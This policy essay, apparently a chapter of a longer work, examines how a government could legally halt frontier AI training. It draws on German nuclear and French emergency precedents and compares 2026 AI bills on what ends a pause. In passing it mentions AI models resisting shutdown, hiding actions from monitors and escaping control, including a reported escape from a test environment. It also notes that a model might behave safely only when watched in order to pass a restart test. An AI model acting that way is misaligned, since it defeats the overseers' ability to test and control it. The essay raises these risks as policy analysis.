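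RWE could probably have restarted Biblis even sooner. Its lawsuit suspended the order under German law because Hesse had not declared it immediately enforceable. But restarting would have been expensive and unpopular, and the state premier had warned RWE that the authorities would act against a restart. A few weeks of electricity would also have been worth little if parliament was about to close the plant permanently. An AI company might reason differently, since a few weeks of training could produce a finished model that it could keep using abroad.

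The moratorium's legal faults cost surprisingly little. E.ON claimed about €380 million for lost production and EnBW claimed €261 million, but regional courts rejected both claims in 2016 because the companies had not challenged the orders at the time, as RWE had done. An AI developer's lawyers would know to sue in the first week, so similar faults in a halt to AI training could cost more.

The permanent law cost much more. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it, but held that the state owed compensation for two kinds of loss. One was money that companies had spent in reliance on the longer reactor lifetimes promised in 2010. The other was electricity that the 2002 law had allowed RWE and Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, to produce but that they could no longer produce before the new closing dates. In 2020 the court ruled that Parliament's first attempt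 to arrange payment was inadequate. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion, including €1.43 billion for Vattenfall and €880 million for RWE.

The court counted spending only up to 16 March 2011, the date of the ministry's letter asking for the shutdown, because companies could no longer reasonably rely on the longer working lives after that. The moratorium therefore limited the compensation owed later, even though its legal basis was poor. An early AI halt might also limit compensation, since a developer that ordered chips afterwards would find it hard to claim it had no warning. The electricity allowances suggest another precaution, which is to avoid giving each developer a right to a fixed amount of training. If a later law took that right away, the government might have to pay for the unused part.

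### France from 2015 to 2021

France replaced its emergency powers without a gap, but its example worries people who fear that temporary powers will become permanent. After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency, which Parliament extended six times.

| Extension law | Emergency continued until |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | Late February 2016 |
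| 19 February 2016 | Late May 2016 |
| 20 May 2016 | Late July 2016 |
| 21 July 2016 | January 2017 |
| 19 December 2016 | 15 July 2017 |
| 11 July 2017 | 1 November 2017 |

The government had tried to end the emergency sooner. In June 2016, Parliament passed a law that gave police and prosecutors additional powers against terrorism under ordinary law. On 14 July, President François Hollande said this law made it possible to let the emergency lapse later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week, Parliament had extended the emergency by six months. A frightened government may therefore keep its emergency powers even when a replacement law is ready in time.

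The December extension came early because the prime minister had resigned to run for president, which under French law would have ended the emergency 15 days later. Parliament passed the extension in time and suspended that rule for the coming elections.

In 2017 the new president, Emmanuel Macron, planned the handover more carefully. His government presented a security Bill in June, then obtained one last extension of the emergency to cover the months Parliament would need. The Bill became law on 30 October, and the emergency ended two days later. The Act gave the authorities ordinary versions of four emergency powers, which let them set up security zones around events, close places of worship that promoted terrorism, restrict the movements of suspects, and search homes.

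Critics said the government was ending the emergency by making it permanent. UN human rights experts gave a similar warning before the vote. Applied to AI, the objection is that a minister could use a frightening test result to stop one training run for 30 days, then use the fear to pass a law that would never have passed in calmer times. Inspectors given the power to enter data centres to enforce the halt might keep that power after the halt ended, and a later government might want to use it for something else.

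Supporters of the law could reply that it was narrower than the emergency powers. During the emergency, police searched more than 4,000 homes and other places without a judge's permission, but the new law required them to get it. Officials had been able to confine a suspect to one address for up to 12 hours a day, but could now only forbid the suspect to leave an area at least as large as a municipality. The new powers also applied only to terrorism, whereas in 2015 officials had used the emergency to place environmental activists under house arrest before the Paris climate conference.

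Parliament had also added a sunset clause that would end the four powers at the end of 2020, so that legislators could see how officials had used them. In December 2020, during the pandemic, Parliament extended the powers by seven months. On 30 July 2021, one day before they would have lapsed, a new law made them permanent. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down a provision that would have let officials restrict some released prisoners for two years instead of one.

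The powers lasted as long as the critics said they would, though they had become narrower, as the supporters said. Legislators voting on a replacement AI law should probably assume that it will outlive its sunset clause, and limit from the start what officials can use each power for. The critics' objection matters less for the halt itself, because supporters of a long pause openly want a lasting restriction, and an ordinary law is a more honest way to get one than declaring an emergency twenty-four times.

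### What the new law has to settle

An emergency order can leave a lot vague because it will soon lapse and ministers can explain it to a few companies by phone, but a law that may last for years has to work for companies nobody has thought of yet.

| Question | An emergency order could | A replacement law would need |
|---|---|---|
| What is banned? | Name one training run | A general threshold, and someone with the power to change it |
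| Who is in charge? | Leave it to a minister | A regulator with money and technical staff |
| How do officials check? | Send inspectors for a few weeks | Regular reports from developers, rights of entry and protection for trade secrets |
| How can a company object? | Leave it to the ordinary courts | An appeal to people who understand the tests, with a deadline |
| When can training restart? | Simply expire | A test, and a named person who decides whether the model has passed |

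These choices depend on each other. A low threshold would cover more companies and so require more inspectors, and a regulator with too few inspectors might approve restarts without proper tests. The appeal rules matter especially for a halt. If an appeal suspended the order, as RWE's lawsuit did, a company could resume training by filing one. If the order stayed in force and the appeal took two years, the company might win only after its model had become worthless. A short deadline for deciding appeals would be fairer to the company and safer for the public.

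By June 2026, MPs had got as far as considering New Clause 12, an amendment that would have let the government create "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres and AI systems. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the clause. A minister who used the powers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres would have needed equipment for a safe shutdown, secure lines to the minister and regular emergency exercises. If the minister stepped in because an operator had broken these rules, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the action or order compensation.

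The clause would not have stopped the training run in the example. The minister could have acted only if an AI system already available to many people, or to providers of essential services, had helped to compromise an important network. A half-trained model that nobody outside the company can use does not meet that condition. The clause was also brief about restarting. Operators would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat, but later regulations were to supply the details. Proposed AI laws differ widely on what should end a halt, and a drafter with 30 days could easily leave that part until last.

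### Drafting the law in advance

Governments can save time by writing the law before the emergency. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, made this case in *Preparing for AI security incidents* in September 2025. As Whittaker explains in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre argued that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relied too much on AI companies' voluntary promises.

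The think tank wanted these powers in the AI Bill that the government was then expected to publish. During an emergency, ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents so that the government would learn of problems early. The government would also rehearse its response with the leading companies and publish a national AI security strategy, modelled on Britain's existing strategy for biological threats.

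Britain has drafted emergency laws before it needed them. From 1911, officials kept a War Book, a manual of what each department should do if war broke out. Mason, in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, argues that the 1939 edition would have been impossible without existing emergency powers and the earlier War Books. Ministers had draft legislation ready, and Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day in August 1939, more than a week before Britain declared war.

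Drafting the law in advance would also give critics time to find mistakes. In its 2021 report, the House of Lords Constitution Committee said that fast-tracking is never a desirable alternative to planning for a crisis. *This house ought not to legislate in such a mood* argues that the terrorism law of 1974 set a pattern of governments responding to security emergencies by hurrying Bills through Parliament. In 2003, when no particular emergency was pressing, Parliament examined the Civil Contingencies Bill in draft, a year before passing it.

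But a law prepared in advance may not fit the emergency that occurs. Influenza planners did not expect long national lockdowns, which may help explain why the Coronavirus Act contained no power to impose one in England. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience concentrated on acute incidents, such as an attack on infrastructure, and restricting access to a model would not stop a company from training the next one. The Centre's proposed power to direct companies might cover a training halt, but a court would be more likely to accept that it did if the Act mentioned training.

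Parliament could pass the replacement law before an emergency, or ministers could keep it as a draft until one occurs. A power already in force could stop a training run within hours, without the need for temporary emergency measures. But a future minister could use it on weak evidence, and companies would lobby for years to narrow it. A published draft carries less risk because Parliament would still have to vote for it in the emergency, but that vote might not come in time. Ministers could combine the two by asking Parliament to pass the reporting and inspection rules now, so that inspectors are in place before they are needed, and keeping a short Bill for the halt itself ready to introduce. Officials would have to revise the draft Bill at least once a year to keep its computing threshold up to date.

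## How proposed AI laws decide when a pause ends

A government drafting a halt in advance has to decide how the halt will end, and the AI bills of 2026 offer several options. Some orders under these bills would lapse after a few months unless an official renewed them, while others would have no end date. Two bills would impose a pause until Congress or a new regulator had finished a specified task.

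The AI Kill Switch Act and New Clause 12, the British amendment on last-resort powers, mainly concern models already in use. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development as well. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Casar and the independent senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Sanders also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop companies from building the data centers where they train models. The remaining proposal is ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill for Britain.

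| Proposal | What starts the stop | Does it reach training? | Who reviews it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | An order after a serious incident | Probably not | The department, then an appeals court | No rule |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | An order based on an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | The department, then a federal court | 45 days, then 90 days at a time, or earlier if the risk passes |
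| New Clause 12 (UK) | A direction after AI helps to compromise an important network | Only by closing the data centre | Parliament debates it, and the High Court hears some cases | A report and repairs, with no date |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | A direction when a model nears a dangerous level of skill | Yes | The minister, before each renewal | Up to six months at a time |
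| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | The Act itself | Yes | Nobody named in the sponsors' summary | A working regulator with rules and a review process |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (US) | The Act itself | No, only building and upgrading | Congress | A later law that expressly ends it |

### Orders against particular models

Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the homeland security secretary can act only after a "covered incident". This means that a model resists a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from a monitoring system or escapes control, or that its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Events in structured testing do not count, so the alarming test result of 1 March would not justify an order. People could dispute whether the OpenAI escape of July 2026 counts, because the models started in a test environment but did their damage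 outside it.

The secretary can order any proportionate action. The bill's examples are stopping a model from producing answers, cutting off its users, suspending particular accounts and shutting the model down. These all apply to a model that is already running. When the US Supreme Court ruled on the eviction ban, it interpreted a broad power in light of the examples listed beside it, so a government might struggle to argue that this power also covers stopping a training run. The bill covers only companies that sell access to a model and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A well-funded developer with no product would not be covered unless the department widened the definition, which it must review every year.

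The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. But the order has no expiry date, and there is no test for lifting it and no procedure for a company that repairs its model after those 60 days. The secretary could presumably withdraw the order by letter, as the commerce secretary did with the controls on Anthropic's models.

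New Clause 12 is nearly as vague about how a shutdown ends. Sobel, in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, does not say who would decide that an operator had done enough to reopen its data centre. The debate in Parliament would not settle whether the shutdown continued. The right to go to the High Court covers only action over a breach of the rules, so a company would have to challenge the original direction by ordinary judicial review.

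The FRONTIER Act, which has much more detailed rules, lets the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon (including a cyberweapon), committing a serious crime without real human oversight, or evading control. A model that could help people attack the power grid three months from now might well qualify, although its developer would argue that the danger is not yet impending.

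Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The order lapses on 15 April at the latest unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order, which needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. A two-year halt would need at least seven renewals. Congress would receive a copy of each renewal within three days but would not vote on it.

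Every order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the order if the company meets those criteria, or if lifting it would not create an imminent catastrophic risk. The second rule suits a training halt well because the secretary has to consider what would happen if training resumed, not whether the stopped model has done any harm. The company can apply for release at any time and should get an answer within 14 days.

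The FRONTIER Act would also be the only law under which any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The president could no longer use national emergency powers or export controls for that purpose. Officials might try to get around this by giving a different reason for a restriction. The June order on Anthropic's models, for example, relied partly on the danger from foreign military intelligence.

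The bill's definition of a frontier model makes it harder to halt a training run partway through. The definition covers a model that a company "trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer halfway through a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations has used only 0.75 × 10²⁶, and could argue that no frontier model exists yet. The government would reply that the bill's definition of a developer includes a company that has only begun to train a frontier model.

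Officials can raise that threshold but not lower it. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then in two years a company could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below the threshold. If they become ten times as efficient each year, which is the higher estimate, the company would need only 10²⁴.

Under ControlAI's simpler Bill, a minister can give an emergency direction if a listed skill in a model "has reached, or is approaching" a level that threatens national security. One listed skill is breaking into computer systems independently, so a direction could stop the training run in the example if the model can do this without much human guidance, but not if it only advises human hackers. A direction lasts up to six months, so a two-year halt would take three renewals. For each renewal, the minister has to review the evidence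 and give Parliament a statement of reasons, but Parliament does not vote.

The Bill creates no appeal, so a company would have to seek judicial review. Separately, it would outlaw work intended to develop superintelligence, as well as research that AI systems conduct largely by themselves. Those bans would last until Parliament repealed them.

### Pauses that wait for a regulator or a new law

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development without requiring an incident or a test result to trigger the pause. According to the sponsors' summary, the pause would last until a new federal regulator "is up and running" and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency with an expert advisory board. People who broke the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call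 the corporate death penalty.

This pause depends on whether the government is ready to review the most advanced models, so in principle it could end while those models were as dangerous as before. The permanent ban on superintelligence would continue, but it defines superintelligence broadly enough to cause disputes about ordinary frontier work. The definition includes any system that matches human thinking across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

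The data centre bill would stop companies from building or upgrading data centres but not from training AI, so they could keep training in the centres they already have but could not add much capacity. A construction ban would limit the build-up of better chips but not the development of better methods, so it would be useful alongside a training halt but a weak substitute for one.

Sanders' moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions, and one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium. Under those laws, the government would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and nearby communities could veto them.

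One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could repeal the moratorium in a sentence without meeting any of the listed conditions. The requirement for express words mainly keeps the moratorium from ending by accident, for example if a judge decided that a new AI law had implicitly replaced it.

The industry's objections are mostly economic. In the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warns of lost jobs, lost tax revenue and rationed access to digital services. The last complaint has some merit, because the bill covers large, densely powered data centres even if they do no AI work.

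### How far the proposals have got

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act appeared the same week. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September the full House had not taken up any of them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported almost no chance of a law before the November elections.

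Sanders introduced the data centre bill in the Senate on 25 March. A House version followed on 24 June and went to committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Sanders and Casar announced their superintelligence ban on 3 September, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported its launch on 23 September.

Other proposals are still at an early stage. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators have been negotiating a bill that includes a power to block unsafe models. On 19 November, three House members from both parties published an outline of a broad AI safety law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline does not yet include the legal wording that would determine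 how any halt ends. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

In Britain, MPs had not decided on New Clause 12 by 3 June, and the government later rejected similar powers in the Lords. ControlAI's Bill has a backbench sponsor, and backbench Bills rarely pass unless the government gives them parliamentary time. If this one passed, it would take effect three months after Royal Assent, so emergency regulations might have to cover about three more months.

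### How each kind of end can come too early

A halt with a fixed end date expires whether or not the danger has passed, and the FRONTIER Act makes a missed deadline unusually hard to fix. The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the department misses 15 April, the company can resume training, and the government needs materially new evidence to stop it again. A British minister in that position could make new regulations.

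The hearing makes the timetable tighter. If the company waits until 11 March to apply, the secretary has until 10 April to decide and cannot issue the final order before deciding. A decision on 10 April would leave five days to issue the order, so the halt would lapse if the department ran a week late on its first case.

A pause ends too early when the conditions for ending it are too easy to meet. A president who disliked the pause could appoint a small staff, publish a few undemanding rules and announce that the new regulator was operating. The regulator might also disappear later. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an essay from the Canary Institute, recalls the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 to investigate serious hacks. A departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. A statute would make the new AI agency harder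 to abolish, but a later president could still leave it without money or staff. The summary does not provide for the pause to return.

The same essay finds several weaknesses of this kind in the FRONTIER Act. The new under secretary running the system would have no Senate confirmation, fixed term or dedicated funding. Only the licensed auditors of about five very large companies would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary, and the secretary would not have to act on their reports.

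An earlier and longer draft, the Great American AI Act, included $300 million over three years for the Commerce Department's AI centre. Its audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. A long halt could therefore continue after the audits supporting it had ended.

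A halt that only a later statute can lift is the hardest to end early, because both chambers have to pass the statute and the president normally has to sign it. It can still end abruptly if negotiators slip one sentence into a spending bill that Congress has to pass to keep the government open.

### How each kind of end can fail to come

In 1976 California banned new nuclear power stations until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Fifty years later the federal government still had not approved one. The condition was clear enough, but the affected companies could do almost nothing to meet it. A pause that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe could also last for decades, and some of its supporters would be content with that.

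A regulator may also take years to start work. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but senators who wanted a weaker bureau blocked the confirmation of a director until July 2013. If the regulator under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act needed a confirmed head before it could make rules, senators who wanted a longer pause could use the same tactic.

On the other hand, this kind of condition gives AI companies a strong reason to want a regulator. Every month without one would cost them money, so they would probably lobby for its budget and lend it technical help. The risk is that they would want the regulator soon, even if its rules were poor. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, gives companies a reason to want a weak department, because orders lapse if the department is too weak to renew them.

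It therefore matters who writes the test for restarting. A company that wrote its own test could make the pause as short as it liked. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations asked for binding standards set by the government, with mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

An expiry date does not guarantee that a pause ends either. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor ControlAI's Bill limits the total length of a pause, and both let a single official renew the order. American presidents have renewed some national emergencies for decades on similar terms. The FRONTIER Act offers more protection, since each renewal requires new findings that a company can challenge in court. ControlAI's Bill also has a separate suspension notice, of any length the minister chooses, for companies that break its rules or seem likely to.

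Of the three approaches, waiting for a statute is the most likely to make a pause permanent through neglect. The emergency that kept American export controls in force lasted 17 years because Congress had no pressing need to replace it. Sanders' moratorium would put more pressure on Congress, because data centre builders are powerful and would complain loudly. But Congress would still have to agree on a statute, and by autumn 2026 it had failed to move any of 11 AI bills from committee to the House floor.

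### A twelve-month halt with a restart test

A law could combine these methods so that each offsets another's weakness. For example, a British Act could stop all training above a stated threshold for 12 months, let a company restart early if its model passes a published test, and require a vote in both Houses to extend the halt by up to another year. The Act would also have to specify what happens when somebody misses a deadline.

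| Date | What should happen | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | The Act takes effect and the halt begins | Ministers renew the emergency regulations |
| 1 September 2027 | The regulator publishes a restart test | A stricter test, already in the Act, applies |
| Any day after that | The regulator decides on an application within 30 days | An independent panel decides within another 30 days |
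| 1 March 2028 | The regulator reports on the danger and on every test so far | Outside evaluators report instead |
| By 1 May 2028 | Both Houses vote on an extension | The halt ends on 31 May |
| From 1 June 2028, if the halt has ended | The permitted size of training runs doubles every three months | The limits lapse after 18 months in any case |

The test in the Act applies if the regulator never starts work. It should be strict, so that companies have a reason to help the regulator write a better one. The panel is for cases where the regulator will not decide. The regulator's silence should not count as approval, because a dangerous model could then restart just because an official was ill. It should not count as refusal either, although it does under the AI Kill Switch Act, because a regulator could then prolong the halt by not replying.

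Under this design, a two-year halt would need one extension instead of 24 renewals. If each vote had a 95% chance of passing, the halt would have a 95% chance of lasting two years, compared with 29% under monthly regulations. A five-year halt would need four extensions and have an 81% chance of lasting that long. These figures again treat the votes as independent.

Under the rule in the last row, training would restart gradually rather than suddenly if an extension fails. On the lower estimate of progress, the training that a fixed budget can buy grows about 4.5 times during a 12-month halt. If the limit then doubled every three months while progress continued, developers would catch up with the unrestricted level after about 14 months. On the higher estimate, capability would grow almost as fast as the limit, and catching up would take nearly 40 years. The Act therefore needs the 18-month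 cut-off, because without it the restart could become another permanent restriction.

The design would work differently in the United States. After *Chadha*, Congress could extend the halt only by passing a new law, which the president could veto. The original Act could include a special procedure letting 51 senators pass the extension, but it could not remove the veto. Congress could instead let the commerce secretary extend the halt unless it passed a law against the extension, but it would almost never be able to do so. An American halt would therefore either end easily or hardly end at all, and a 12-month term that Congress must vote to extend would end easily.

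### Objections from both sides

Supporters of a long pause would say that a year is far too short. ControlAI's 20-year proposal would need 19 extensions, and if each had an independent 95% chance of passing, the chance that all would pass is 38%. A renewal could also fail suddenly, as Israel's did in 2022. From 1981 Congress banned new oil leases off much of the American coast through its yearly spending laws. It renewed the ban every year until 2008, when petrol prices reached a record before an election and it let the ban lapse. A boom in a rival country's AI industry might likewise lead legislators to let a training halt lapse.

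They would also distrust the test. Suppose it wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time. A company that could try again every month would have a 46% chance of getting one through within a year. With one attempt every three months, the chance falls to 19%, so the Act should limit retries. A rule in the FRONTIER Act would help by letting the secretary summarily reject a repeated application that contains nothing new. Requiring two teams to pass the model would reduce the error much further if the teams made different mistakes, but both might miss the same hidden ability.

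Models may even learn to pass a restart test without becoming safer. The Canary Institute's essay points out that a developer can stop a model from trying to escape by making it safer or by teaching it to try only when nobody is watching. A restart test might not distinguish between the two, and nobody yet knows what a good test for superintelligence would be. The usual reply is that Parliament can refuse to let any model restart until researchers have a better test, but then companies may never be able to use the early exit.

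Companies would object that the regulator has a strong incentive to fail their models. Officials who approve a dangerous model will be blamed for what it does, while few people will notice the benefits lost when a safe model arrives a year late. Deadlines make officials decide but do not change that incentive, and the independent panel would have the same one. Publishing every result, including existing models' scores on the same test, would at least show whether the regulator demands more of new models than of those the public already uses.

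Companies would also want the test to stay fixed, because the regulator might change the standard after a company had spent six months preparing. The Act could require the regulator to use the test that was in force when the company applied, unless a new danger had been discovered since. But companies would reasonably suspect that officials would use this exception whenever a model was about to pass.

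Opponents of the halt also object that if Parliament votes against an extension in May 2028, the gradual restart would keep the largest training runs illegal for up to another 18 months, giving the losing side most of what it wanted. Shortening the restart to six months would address this, but the limit would then double only twice, to four times its old level, before the restrictions ended. That is just short of the 4.5-fold build-up from the halt itself, which doesn't include any progress developers make during the restart.
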